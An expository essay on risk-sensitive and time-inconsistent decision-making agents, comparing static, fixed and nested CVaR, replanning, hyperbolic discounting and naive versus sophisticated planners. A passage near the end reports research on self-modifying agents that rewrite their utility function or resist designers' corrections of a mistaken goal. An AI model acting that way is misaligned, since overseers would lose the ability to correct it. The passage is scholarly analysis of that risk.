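Policy-gradient methods evaluate plans from the start of an episode without a Bellman equation. To optimize CVaR, the program runs many episodes with its current policy and finds the α-quantile of their returns. It then adjusts the policy to make the episodes below that quantile less likely, in proportion to how far below it they fall. Aviv Tamar and colleagues derived a gradient of this kind in 2015.

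In the two-choice tree, let q be the probability that the policy goes left at B. The CVaR of the whole episode is 0.7q, so training pushes q towards 1. The agent learns to go left even though the policy's only input is that it is at B, and it stores neither a threshold nor a record of the earlier risk. The closed branch affects the choice at B through the policy's parameters, because training compared complete episodes that began at A.

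The result of the four-version test then depends on how the tester runs it. A single trained copy goes left at B whether or not it has survived the earlier risk, so it looks history-independent. If the tester trains a separate copy on each version, the one trained on the fresh version learns to go right and the one trained on the node version learns to go left. The learning algorithm is sensitive to unreachable branches even though the trained policy has no memory of them.

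A memoryless policy cannot always achieve the best CVaR. In the variant where the agent may have collected 1 before reaching B, the best plan is to go left if it has collected nothing and right if it has collected 1, for a CVaR of 0.7. A policy whose only input is B must treat both cases the same way. Always going left gives a CVaR of 0.5, always going right gives 0, and randomising gives something in between. Adding the running total as an input would remove this restriction. Muni and colleagues note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among memoryless policies, which is not sufficient in general.

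Yu and colleagues' method, one of these, learns the distribution of total costs and computes the gradient from it. In a cliff-walking task, it needed far fewer iterations and samples than an earlier method that relied on sampled episodes alone. They prove that it reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, but a better policy may exist elsewhere. These methods also learn slowly when α is small because episodes above the quantile contribute nothing to the gradient, a problem Muni and colleagues refer to as "blindness to success".

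### Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways an agent might be resolute and argues that none of them defeats money-pump arguments. Several have close counterparts in a machine that executes a stored plan.

Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for an agent to follow its plan against its own preference, since the preference is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Whether this objection applies to the machine depends on what counts as the machine's preference. Its learned values at B, given a threshold of 1, rank left above right, so if those values are its preference, it does what it prefers. It acts against its preference only if its preference at B is the one it would have if the episode began there, and the running program never computes that preference.

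Alternatively, adopting a plan might remove the agent's ability to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible for people, who seem able to deviate from any plan they make. It is much more plausible for a program whose policy has exactly one action for each state and threshold. But Gustafsson also objects that such an agent does not face the original decision problem. If the agent can bind itself at the start, the decision tree should include binding as an extra option, and an exploiter could charge a high price for it. A machine that always sets a threshold never had the option of staying unbound, so an exploiter cannot charge it for binding itself. Building such a machine may still be more complex for the designer. Keramati and colleagues, for example, chose a policy that ignores past rewards because it is simpler.

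An agent might also revise its preferences when it adopts a plan. This describes the running threshold well, since the agent starts with CVaR and then maximises the average of min(x, s). Gustafsson replies that if an agent must adopt new preferences to avoid exploitation, something was wrong with the old ones, so that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". This has some force here, because for the rest of the episode the agent has the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser. However, it adopts them to carry out a plan it chose by CVaR, and it would choose a different threshold for a different problem. Its choices across problems still violate independence.

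In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, the essay's author replies to a version of this dilemma that a resolute agent's preference is over the whole trajectory and never changes. Another commenter objects that agents satisfying independence also keep to their plans, so the author needs a case where re-evaluating at a later node would lead to a different choice. It is disputed whether the essay's own example, an agent that maximises the growth of its wealth, is such a case. The static-CVaR agent is a clearer one, because it would go right if it chose a new threshold at B.

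That possibility is also why Gustafsson's objection still has some force. From B, going right is better by the CVaR criterion the designer chose. Gustafsson asks why an agent should care, at a later node, about a plan whose original reasons no longer apply. The stored threshold explains why the machine goes left but does not justify it. To justify it, one would have to explain why risk should be measured over the whole episode, and designers often choose where an episode starts for convenience. If the robot's day were split into two episodes at B, the same objective would favor going right.

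## Agents that evaluate risk stage by stage

A static-CVaR agent's threshold depends on where the episode began, which may be arbitrary. A designer can avoid this dependence by having the agent treat each chance event as a separate gamble and replace it with the sure amount it considers equally good. Researchers call risk measures that work this way nested, or dynamic. An agent that maximises one satisfies history-independence and dynamic consistency but violates reduction, because the value it assigns to a lottery depends on how many stages the lottery has.

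### The nested Bellman equation

Andrzej Ruszczyński set out the general theory in 2010. For CVaR, Lim and Malik write the value of action a in state s as

D(s, a) = CVaR_α[R + γ maxₐ′ D(S′, a′)]

A nested agent uses the ordinary Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the average. It passes back a single number from each next state, already adjusted for risk, and then applies CVaR again to those numbers. A fixed-CVaR agent instead passes back the whole distribution of returns from the next state.

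The value of s depends only on what can follow from s, so the agent is history-independent. The agent also has foresight, since the equation correctly assumes that it will take the action with the highest D in the next state. Raising the value of a later state can never lower the value of an earlier one, so the agent can work backwards, choosing the best action at each node, and the resulting plan is also a best plan from the start.

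*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) restates Ruszczyński's definition of time consistency, which compares two streams of costs that are identical up to some later date. If the first stream will be at least as good as the second at that date, whatever happens in the meantime, it must not be worse now. If a time-consistent measure also adds already known costs to the total and assigns no risk to a stream of zeros, it must have the nested form. Time consistency is more demanding than keeping to a plan in one tree, which a static-CVaR agent also does, because it covers every pair of cost streams.

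The theorem allows the risk measure at each step to depend on everything that has happened so far, so it does not by itself imply history-independence. Ruszczyński added the restriction that the risk measure depend only on the current state.

### The same chances with different values

Lim and Malik's first example shows how reduction fails. At α = 0.2, the lottery that pays 1 unless two 30% events both occur has these values:

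| What the agent evaluates | Possible values | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 30%: 0, 70%: 1 | 0 |
| First stage, with the second replaced by its CVaR | 30%: 0, 70%: 1 | 0 |
| Both stages as one lottery | 9%: 0, 91%: 1 | 0.11/0.2 = 0.55 |

The nested agent would trade a 91% chance of 1, settled by two draws, for any sure sum above zero. If a single draw settled the same lottery, the agent would refuse any sure sum below 0.55. It would therefore pay up to 0.55 to merge the two draws, although merging them changes no payoff or probability.

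In the four-version test, the nested agent violates only the reduction assumption. In the two-choice tree with α = 0.1, going left at B is a gamble on −2 or 1, and going right gives 0. The agent goes right in the fresh and node versions. It also commits to going right in advance, because committing to go left would make B worth −2, and B accounts for the whole worst tenth of what can happen at A. It chooses left only in the one-stage version, where left is worth 0.7 and right is worth 0. The agent would pay nothing to bind itself, so the money pump that uses a binding fee does not work on it.

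Nested evaluation can be less cautious than evaluating a single draw. In the $3,000 problem with α = 0.9, the agent values the 80% gamble at $3,111 at the choice node, and a 25% chance of $3,111 at $519. It values the same overall 20% chance of $4,000 in a single draw at only $444, so it would pay up to $74 to keep the draws separate. Lim and Malik give a similar example in symbols and conclude that nested CVaR can be too optimistic in some problems and too conservative in others.

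### How caution compounds

The errors on the cautious side can be much larger. Gagne and Dayan extended the two-choice tree so that either action at B also has a 10% chance of leading to a new state, D. From D there is a 10% chance of reaching E, and from E a 10% chance of −5. D and E otherwise give 0.

If the agent goes right at A, it has a one in ten thousand chance of ending with −5, which lowers the static CVaR at α = 0.1 by only about 0.005. The nested agent values E at −5, because the worst tenth of outcomes there is −5. The worst tenth at D is reaching E, the worst tenth at B is reaching D, and the worst tenth after going right at A is reaching B, so the agent also values D, B and going right at −5. It therefore goes left and accepts a sure loss of 4.

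At α = 0.1, CVaR can weight a bad outcome at up to ten times its actual probability. Static CVaR applies this factor only once, but nested CVaR can apply it at every stage. Over four stages the factor can reach 10,000, which is enough for nested CVaR to treat this remote chance as a certainty.

The same α can therefore represent different degrees of risk aversion in different problems. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example with two fair coin tosses and four equally likely costs, the two highest of which are 2 and 4. At α = 0.5, static CVaR averages the worst half and gives 3. Nested CVaR counts only the worse side of the coin at each toss and gives 4, the average of the worst quarter. A designer could offset this with a higher α, but how much higher would depend on the number of chance events ahead.

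Stage-by-stage evaluation lowers the value of long series of favourable gambles the most. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider four stages, each with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. At α = 0.1, each stage has a CVaR of −1, so the nested value of the series is −4, while the CVaR of the total is about 0.88. They attribute the difference to nested CVaR's "blindness to the amount of bad luck experienced". Four losses in a row are very unlikely, but an agent that ignores its past counts each possible loss in full, however well the earlier stages went.

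In another of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the episode. At α = 0.1, the nested agent treats each 5% risk as a 50% risk, so the reward's value halves with each extra step. This is exponential discounting, under which the agent's ranking of rewards never reverses as time passes. Under fixed CVaR, the discount rate depends on how many steps away the reward is, so the ranking can reverse.

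### Where the number of stages makes no difference

Gagne and Dayan note that static, fixed and nested CVaR agree at both extremes of α. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and an average of averages is the overall average. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome, and the worst of the worst cases is the overall worst case.

An agent that ranks lotteries only by their worst possible outcome still violates independence. If C's worst outcome is worse than that of either A or B, the agent is indifferent between a mixture of A and C and the corresponding mixture of B and C, even if it strictly prefers A to B. It never reverses a preference, but at the start it may be indifferent between plans that it will strictly rank once it reaches the choice between A and B.

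A third exception, the entropic risk measure, allows intermediate degrees of caution:

ρ(X) = (1/β) log E[e^(βX)]

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse. The measure gives the sure amount that an expected-utility maximiser with utility −e^(βx) considers as good as X. Without discounting, replacing the second stage with its sure equivalent doesn't change the lottery's value, because the exponential at the first stage cancels the logarithm from the second and leaves an average of averages. In Lim and Malik's lottery with β = −1, the second stage is worth 0.584. Substituting that value into the first stage gives 0.856, the same as evaluating both stages as a single draw.

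The formal argument for independence explains why such exceptions are rare. An agent that satisfies all three of the argument's assumptions must, apart from limiting cases, maximise expected utility. If its rewards add up over time and it ignores the running total, adding the same amount to every return must also not change how it ranks its options. Only linear and exponential utility functions have that property. A designer who wants a risk-averse agent that satisfies all three assumptions and keeps no record of past rewards therefore has only one parameter to choose, β.

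Discounting breaks the agreement. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of combining the entropic measure with a discount rate γ. Evaluating the discounted return as a whole requires a risk level of βγᵗ at step t, where β is the initial level. With γ = 0.9, the agent's risk aversion falls to about a third of its original level after ten steps. To follow its plan, the agent needs to know how many steps have passed, but not what happened in them. The paper's own method keeps β constant, so the agent doesn't need to count steps, but it maximises the nested value rather than the value of the whole return. For a given policy, the gap between these two values shrinks to zero as β approaches zero.

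### Theories in which timing matters

A nested-CVaR agent folds back its decision tree in the way Uzi Segal proposed. David Kreps and Evan Porteus had developed a related theory in the late 1970s. Their decision-maker satisfies the expected-utility axioms, including independence, for lotteries that resolve at any one date, but may care whether uncertainty resolves sooner or later.

The discounted nested entropic agent fits their theory. It maximises expected exponential utility within each stage, but it prefers to learn outcomes early. With β = −1 and γ = 0.9, an even chance of receiving 10 two steps from now is worth 0.62 if the draw happens after one step and 0.56 if it happens after two. The agent would give up as much as 0.06 in reward for the earlier draw, even if it could do nothing with the information. Nested CVaR departs further from expected utility because it also violates independence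 within a single stage.

People can have good reasons to want news early, such as anxiety or the need to make other plans. The program's reward doesn't represent any such reasons. Its choices depend on when it gets news because its designer chose a recursion that adjusts for risk at every step.

### Three agents in the same grid

The three uses of CVaR produce different behaviour in Gagne and Dayan's simulated grid, where the agent can head for a goal on the right or quit on the left. At α = 0.18, the fixed-CVaR agent turns back if it slips towards the bottom edge. The static agent keeps going, although it would have tried to quit if it had started in the bottom row. The nested agent heads for the left exit from the beginning, because each step back in its calculation gives more weight to the distant chance of falling. The three agents behave more alike at higher and lower values of α.

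Gagne and Dayan computed the static policy with Chow and colleagues' 2015 method, which Hau and colleagues later showed can miss the optimum. But Gagne and Dayan's explanation of the agent's persistence does not depend on that method, because states in the bottom row belong to the worst outcomes as seen from the start, where static CVaR calls for less caution.

In a second grid, a lava pit lies along the bottom row between the start and the goal. The nested agent climbs straight to the top, crosses, and comes down at the far side. The static agent passes closer to the pit at first and keeps further away later, because escaping an early danger lowers the risk level at which it acts but does not change the nested agent's.

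### Nested risk in language-model training and planning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, used nested CVaR and the entropic measure to train language models. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, while keeping it close to a reference model. In their version, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A risk term at every token penalises departures from the reference model.

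They acknowledge that nested measures "are not law-invariant", meaning two lotteries with the same distribution of totals can have different values. Each stage here is a token, so splitting a word into two tokens would add a risk term without changing the text.

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B on dialogues with an assistant. Their method generally matched or beat earlier ones at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and the models drifted less from the reference model. All three models are old and tiny by the standards of late 2026. The training objective contains a nested risk measure, but the experiments did not include choices between lotteries, so they do not show whether the trained models violate reduction when they act.

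The software that plans a model's actions can also evaluate risk stage by stage. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a planner for AI assistants that decides whether to ask another question before acting. The planner can score a lottery over returns as (1 − μ) times the mean plus μ times the average of a chosen share of the worst returns. By default it averages the scores of later states, but an optional nested mode applies the risk formula to them again. Sengupta gives a computer-checked proof that the nested mode's best plan remains best after every answer.

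This consistency can lead a planner to refuse free information. Suppose an action yields 1 in a safe state and −1 in a risky state, which has a 10% chance. With μ = 0.5 and risk measured over the worst 20% of outcomes, acting at once scores 0.40. The planner could instead run a test that gives some evidence about the state, and then act or wait. Even if the test is free, the best such plan scores only 0.378 in nested mode, so the planner would refuse the test. An agent that evaluated whole plans would have no reason to refuse a free test, because planning to act whatever the result gives the same outcome probabilities as acting at once. The nested planner scores that plan at only 0.23, because the test splits one gamble into two stages.

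Sengupta then ran the planner on 300 randomly generated decision problems with a rare bad state, a bold action that loses heavily in that state, safer alternatives, and sensors that cost something to consult. No language model took part. Nested mode did not reliably protect against the worst outcomes of the whole episode:

| Weight on risk (μ) | Share of worst outcomes | Effect of nested mode |
|---|---|---|
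| 0.25 | 10% | average of the worst outcomes fell by about 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20% | no detectable change in the worst outcomes |
| 0.5 | 5% | average of the worst outcomes rose by 0.024 to 0.040; overall mean fell by 0.027 to 0.037 |
| 1 | 5% | planner always waited |

At the lowest weight, the chance of a large loss rose by a third. A useful sensor reading spreads out the scores of the states that follow it, and the nested formula penalises that spread. The mildly risk-averse planner therefore used its sensors less often and took the bold action without checking for the bad state.

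## Planners that recompute their plan at every step

Many programs use a model of their environment to make a new plan before each action. They carry out the plan's first action, discard the rest and plan again from wherever they end up. This doesn't lead the program to abandon its earlier plan if it ranks plans by a nested risk measure or by expected return with exponential discounting, but with most other criteria it can make the program a naive chooser.

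### Model predictive control and tree search

Engineers call this method model predictive control. A controller for a car might plan the steering for the next five seconds, apply the first tenth of a second of that plan, measure the car's position, and compute a new plan. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways, the next plan starts from the new position.

Tree search applies the same loop to discrete choices, such as moves in a game. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) uses a tree with decision nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where the environment responds. The program simulates thousands of futures, concentrating on actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, and then takes the action that looks best. It usually cannot search to the end of the problem, so it must estimate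 the value of the positions where it stops. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a learned value function for this. Some agents built on language models also replan as they go.

### When replanning is harmless

An agent that exactly maximises expected return with exponential discounting is dynamically consistent. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, state dynamic consistency as the condition that the best plan made at any later time prescribes the same actions from then on as the best plan made at the start, apart from ties. A planner that discards its plan therefore computes the same one again.

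Real planners only approximate this. Lamont and colleagues tested a tree-search planner on a task in which the agent can take 4 points at any step or follow a route that yields nothing for five steps and 1,000 points on the sixth. They found that no action departed from the plan made one step earlier at any exponential discount rate. At a rate of 0.5, however, the agent switched erratically between the two options, probably because they had nearly the same value and the search was too inaccurate to distinguish them.

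A limited planning horizon can cause more serious trouble. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which rises the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. For a planner that always looks two steps ahead, stopping at the next step yields a larger reward than stopping now, so it waits. The same is true at every step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4.

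The two-step planner gives full weight to the next two steps and none to anything later, and this window moves forward with the agent. A planner whose window ends on a fixed date avoids the resulting inconsistency. Model predictive control normally uses a moving window, so it can be inconsistent even when its objective is an ordinary sum of rewards. An accurate value function at the end of the window removes the inconsistency by accounting for later rewards. Lattimore and Hutter note that the inconsistency rarely does serious harm to game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

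### A sure payment before the two-choice tree

A planner that reapplies CVaR from scratch at every step has a different problem, which a longer horizon does not solve. Suppose that in Gagne and Dayan's two-choice tree, with α = 0.1, the agent can also take a sure 0.5 at A and stop.

| Planner | Expects to do at B | Does at A | Does at B | CVaR seen from A | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
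| Naive replanner | go left | goes right | goes right | 0 | 1.80 |
| Sophisticated planner | go right | takes 0.5 | (never gets there) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Planner that keeps its plan | go left | goes right | goes left | 0.7 | 1.87 |

The naive replanner calculates that going right at A and left at B has a CVaR of 0.7, so it declines the payment. If it reaches B, it plans again as if the episode began there, so it goes right and ends with 0. By the standard it used at A, the policy it carries out is worth 0, which is less than the payment it declined.

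Like the fixed-CVaR agents described earlier, this planner violates only one of the three assumptions, dynamic consistency. It is a naive chooser in the full sense because it wrongly predicts that it will follow the plan that is best by CVaR.

The sophisticated planner predicts that it would go right at B, so going right at A is worth 0 to it and it takes the 0.5. It would pay up to 0.2 to bind itself to going left at B. A nested planner would also take the 0.5 but would pay nothing to bind itself, because it does not prefer going left there. An observer who saw only the choice at A could not distinguish the two planners.

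The naive replanner does worse than the sophisticated planner only by its own measure. It receives 2 in nine out of ten episodes, and its average return is more than three times the sophisticated planner's. A designer who cared mainly about the average would prefer the naive replanner here.

The naive replanner fails because, along with its old plan, it discards the information that connects its present choice to the whole episode. Recomputing the plan does not cause the failure, since a planner that stored a threshold at the start, as the static-CVaR agent does, would still go left if it recomputed its plan at B.

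### Discounting as a second source of inconsistency

An agent can also abandon its plans when no chance is involved, because of how it weighs delays. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets the agent's impatience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the effect with k = 1 and a choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next:

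| When the agent evaluates the choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $100 is due | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |
| On the day the $100 is due | 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

The agent plans to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100. If it maximises the average of its discounted rewards, its ranking of lotteries at any one moment still satisfies independence. In that case it fails dynamic consistency for an unrelated reason, and satisfying independence is not enough to make it keep its plans.

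Lattimore and Hutter work out which discount functions avoid such reversals. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward at time t. Its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive constant cₖ such that

dₖ(t) = cₖ d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

so that time rescales all the remaining weights equally. If the weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that qualifies, as Robert Strotz had shown in the 1950s. Weights that depend on the agent's age can also qualify. Lattimore and Hutter prove, too, that small departures from a consistent discount function, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

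Large departures from earlier plans can greatly reduce an agent's total reward. At one hyperbolic setting, Lamont and colleagues' planner planned at every step to take 4 points now and then start on the long route to 1,000 points. It took the 4 points each time and never set out. Over 200 steps it earned 792 points, while an agent that always followed the long route earned 33,000. With a discount function based on age, the planner took the small reward for about 100 steps and gradually switched to the long route. It earned 15,412 points, and none of its actions departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

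### Predicting one's own impatience

Evans and colleagues write naive and sophisticated planners as two versions of one program. The expected utility of action a in state s, at delay d, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the planner expects to take there. The naive planner predicts a′ by asking what it would choose in s′ at delay d + 1, which keeps its present view of the future. The sophisticated planner uses delay 0, because s′ will be the present when it gets there. Both planners use delay 0 when they actually choose, so only the sophisticated one predicts itself correctly.

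In their example, an agent sets out for a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The naive planner takes that route, finds the doughnuts too tempting once they are close, and stops there. The sophisticated planner takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour alone does not prove foresight, because the agent might have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues built these models to infer people's preferences from their behavior, and their program has to compare such explanations.

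Foresight can lead to better results, though it doesn't always. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan 2016) studies agents that multiply immediate costs and rewards by a factor b > 1. Suppose b = 2 and a task costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, the naive agent compares 2 for doing the task now with 1.5 for doing it on Friday, and waits. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25, and waits again. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that if it waits, it will end up doing the task on Saturday, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and does the task immediately.

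Now suppose the agent can collect a single reward, which grows from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 over four days. The naive agent plans to wait until day four but takes the 2.25 on day three. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last day. It would take the reward on day three rather than wait for day four, so on day two it would expect only 2.25 from waiting and would take the 1.5, which feels like 3. On day one it therefore expects only 1.5 from waiting and takes the 1, which feels like 2.

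Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this contrast is general. When agents minimise costs, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the minimum, while the ratio of a naive agent's cost to the minimum can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When agents collect rewards, a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share.

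### Building in foresight

A designer who wants foresight under an inconsistent criterion can treat the agent at each step as a separate player. Lesmana and Pun's method looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating, given what the later players will do. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, choosing each action given the actions that will follow. In the two-choice tree with the payment, it would choose to go right at B and then choose the 0.5 at A.

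The calculation is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the players use different criteria. The value at one step can't be computed from the value at the next step alone, so the algorithm also has to track how an earlier player would score later actions. Lesmana and Pun adapt Q-learning and another standard training method to this setting, and use them to choose investments by the mean and variance of final wealth.

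They prefer the equilibrium to the plan that is best at the start because an agent acting for a person should be able to reassess its plan as the environment changes. This is a good reason to recompute plans but a weaker reason to give up the original objective, because a complete plan already specifies what to do after each chance event it allows for. If the agent learns that its model was wrong, it can revise the model and still judge plans by their effect on the whole episode.

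*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) describes an algorithm that gradually gives foresight to a naive agent facing a problem such as when to leave a casino. The algorithm first records what the agent does at every point when it acts naively. The agent then chooses each action again, assuming that it will later act as recorded. The algorithm repeats this second step with the updated record until the choices stop changing.

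In a problem with T periods, the agent becomes fully sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds. Its behaviour becomes correct near the end first, because little or nothing follows, and each round extends the correct part back by at least one step. One round is enough in the two-choice tree with the payment, because the agent then has a record of going right at B and takes the 0.5 the second time.

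A program that can solve the problem backwards finds the sophisticated policy in a single pass, so it doesn't need these rounds. Hu and Zhou use the number of rounds mainly to measure how inconsistent an agent's preferences are. In their casino example, the agent follows cumulative prospect theory, a rank-dependent theory that also treats gains and losses differently. The more the agent's decision weights distort the probabilities, the more rounds it needs.

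### Keeping the original objective under general discounting

*Decoupling Time and Risk*, by Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), combines the two sources of inconsistency, risk measures and non-exponential discounting. Their agent avoids deviations, rather than predicting them, by judging every choice on how it affects the objective the agent had at the start. To do this, it adds a running total of rewards and the number of steps taken to its state, and works backwards from a known final step.

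They call the agent time-consistent, and it does carry out its plan, as a resolute chooser would. But its choices depend on its history. In the example with $100 and $110, it waits for the $110 on day 30 because it still uses the weights from the start. A copy facing the same choice for the first time would take the $100.

Moghimi and colleagues used a small grid to show how risk and delay interact. The agent commits to one of six targets that differ in payoff, risk and distance. They combined three attitudes to risk with two discount functions, and each of the six combinations favoured a different target. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but made both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. Hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps of delay heavily and later steps only slightly, so a risk-averse agent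 that has to travel some way in any case loses little by going further for a safer payoff.

An earlier method, by William Fedus and colleagues, learned hyperbolically discounted values but used a policy that did not depend on how much time had passed. Moghimi and colleagues' time-dependent version did better on Atari games, which suggests that leaving out elapsed time reduced performance.

### Majumdar and Pavone's case for time-consistent robots

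A designer can also choose a criterion under which the problem never arises, as Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017). They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and define the robot's risk as the size of the deposit.

They propose six axioms for the deposit. For example, two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit, and doubling every cost doubles the deposit. CVaR satisfies all six, but the popular alternative of adding the variance to the mean does not. That alternative can favour a controller whose costs are never lower and sometimes higher. If one controller's equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other's are 2, 2, 3 and 4, the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, so the robot picks the second.

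For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and Pavone add two requirements. The robot's decisions must not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur, and if one situation will be less risky than another at the next step whatever happens, it must count as less risky now. CVaR applied to the total cost violates the second requirement. Suppose α = 2/3 and a coin toss leads either to a cost of zero or to a gamble with a one-third chance of costing 2 and a two-thirds chance of gaining 2. After the toss, the CVaR is zero either way, so the agency would require no deposit. Before the toss, the CVaR, which is the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes, is a cost of 0.5. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example and regard such an assessment as irrational.

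Majumdar and Pavone therefore advise building up risk from one-step measures, which produces the nested form. A robot that does this can safely replan at every step. But nested measures violate reduction, so their own axiom about equal distributions holds for each step but not for the whole task. They do not discuss this conflict, though they acknowledge that nested measures are harder to interpret and ask whether this difficulty can be avoided.

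The conflict is hard to avoid under Majumdar and Pavone's axioms. The entropic risk measure avoids it when there is no discounting, but violates their axiom about doubling costs.

Their argument is most convincing if the agency reviews the deposit at every step, since it would be odd to demand money today that it will certainly return tomorrow. But an insurer that covers a whole journey cares about the distribution of the total cost. It would have little reason to want a robot that accepts a large sure loss to avoid a very small chance of a slightly larger one, as the nested agent does in Gagne and Dayan's longer tree.

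### Planners that can change their own goals

Replanning does not change the planner's criterion. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own program, and it would then need to predict what the rewritten program would do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues analyse agents that can replace their policy or utility function whenever they act. These agents maximise expected utility with exponential discounting, so the analysis does not cover hyperbolic discounting or risk measures.

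They compare three ways of valuing an action a after a history h. Let h′ be the history one step later, u the current utility function and π the current policy, and let u_next and π_next be the ones that will be in place after the action:

- hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π_next)]

V is the value of what follows if the agent uses the policy in brackets. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use their current one. Only the realistic agent predicts its later choices with the policy it will be using when it makes them.

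Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. The hedonistic agent types the command, because no other action can score higher, and afterwards has no reason to win. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it assumes that its current policy will choose its future actions whatever it types now, so it might make this change, or a more damaging one, by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would play worse chess. It judges that outcome by its current utility function, so it has a reason not to type the command.

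The ignorant agent makes much the same mistake as the naive replanner. Each has a model of the world that leaves out a change in how it will choose. The change is a new program for the ignorant agent and a fresh application of CVaR for the naive replanner.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the hedonistic agent would still set its utility to 1 if it were redefined to predict its later actions with π_next. To avoid the change, an agent has to predict its successor's behaviour and also judge that behaviour by its own present goals. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value, and its result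 included changes to the agent's discounting. Everitt and colleagues' result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes that the agent's present and later selves rank the remaining plans in the same way. A sophisticated CVaR planner in the two-choice tree with the payment does not meet that condition. Rewriting itself at A to go left at B would raise its CVaR from 0.5 to 0.7, so foresight gives it a reason to change its later preferences, as in the $3,000 problem.

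Even a realistic agent with exponential discounting may modify itself in ways its designers don't want. Everitt and colleagues note that it may remove its own tendency to explore, since random actions usually lower its expected utility. It would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function, because it would judge the correction by the mistaken function.

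## Agents that look only one step ahead

If a planner's window shrinks to a single step, it has no plan left to keep or abandon. A myopic agent picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so its designer has in effect set the discount rate γ to zero:

π(s) = argmaxₐ r(s, a)

Contextual bandits are a common example. The program sees some information about the current case, picks one of several actions, and receives a reward for that action alone. The method assumes the action has no effect on the next case. Many recommendation systems work this way. They predict which video a user is most likely to click, show it, and treat the user's next visit as a new problem.

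### Which assumptions a myopic agent satisfies

A myopic agent, which looks only one step ahead, lacks foresight by design because it doesn't take later choices into account. A naive chooser also lacks foresight, but it compares whole plans. Suppose a $100 key opens a box containing $1,000 at the next step. The naive chooser buys the key, but the myopic agent doesn't because it considers only the price.

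A myopic agent makes no plans, so it can't depart from one. It can still fail the four-version test for dynamic consistency, because the test compares choices, whether or not the agent planned them. If the agent ranks immediate payoffs with the rank-dependent weights from the earlier example, and each version pays out before the agent's next step, it makes the same four choices as a naive or sophisticated chooser.

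That result depends on where the designer sets the boundaries between steps. If a step ends after the first draw, committing to either option earns no immediate reward, so the agent is indifferent between them. But it strictly prefers the gamble when a single draw determines the outcome. Reduction therefore holds only for lotteries that begin and end within one step.

Whether an agent satisfies history-independence depends on its inputs, and a policy with no memory satisfies it automatically. A recommender's inputs usually include the user's history, but if it maximises its reward exactly, it uses that history only to predict the next click.

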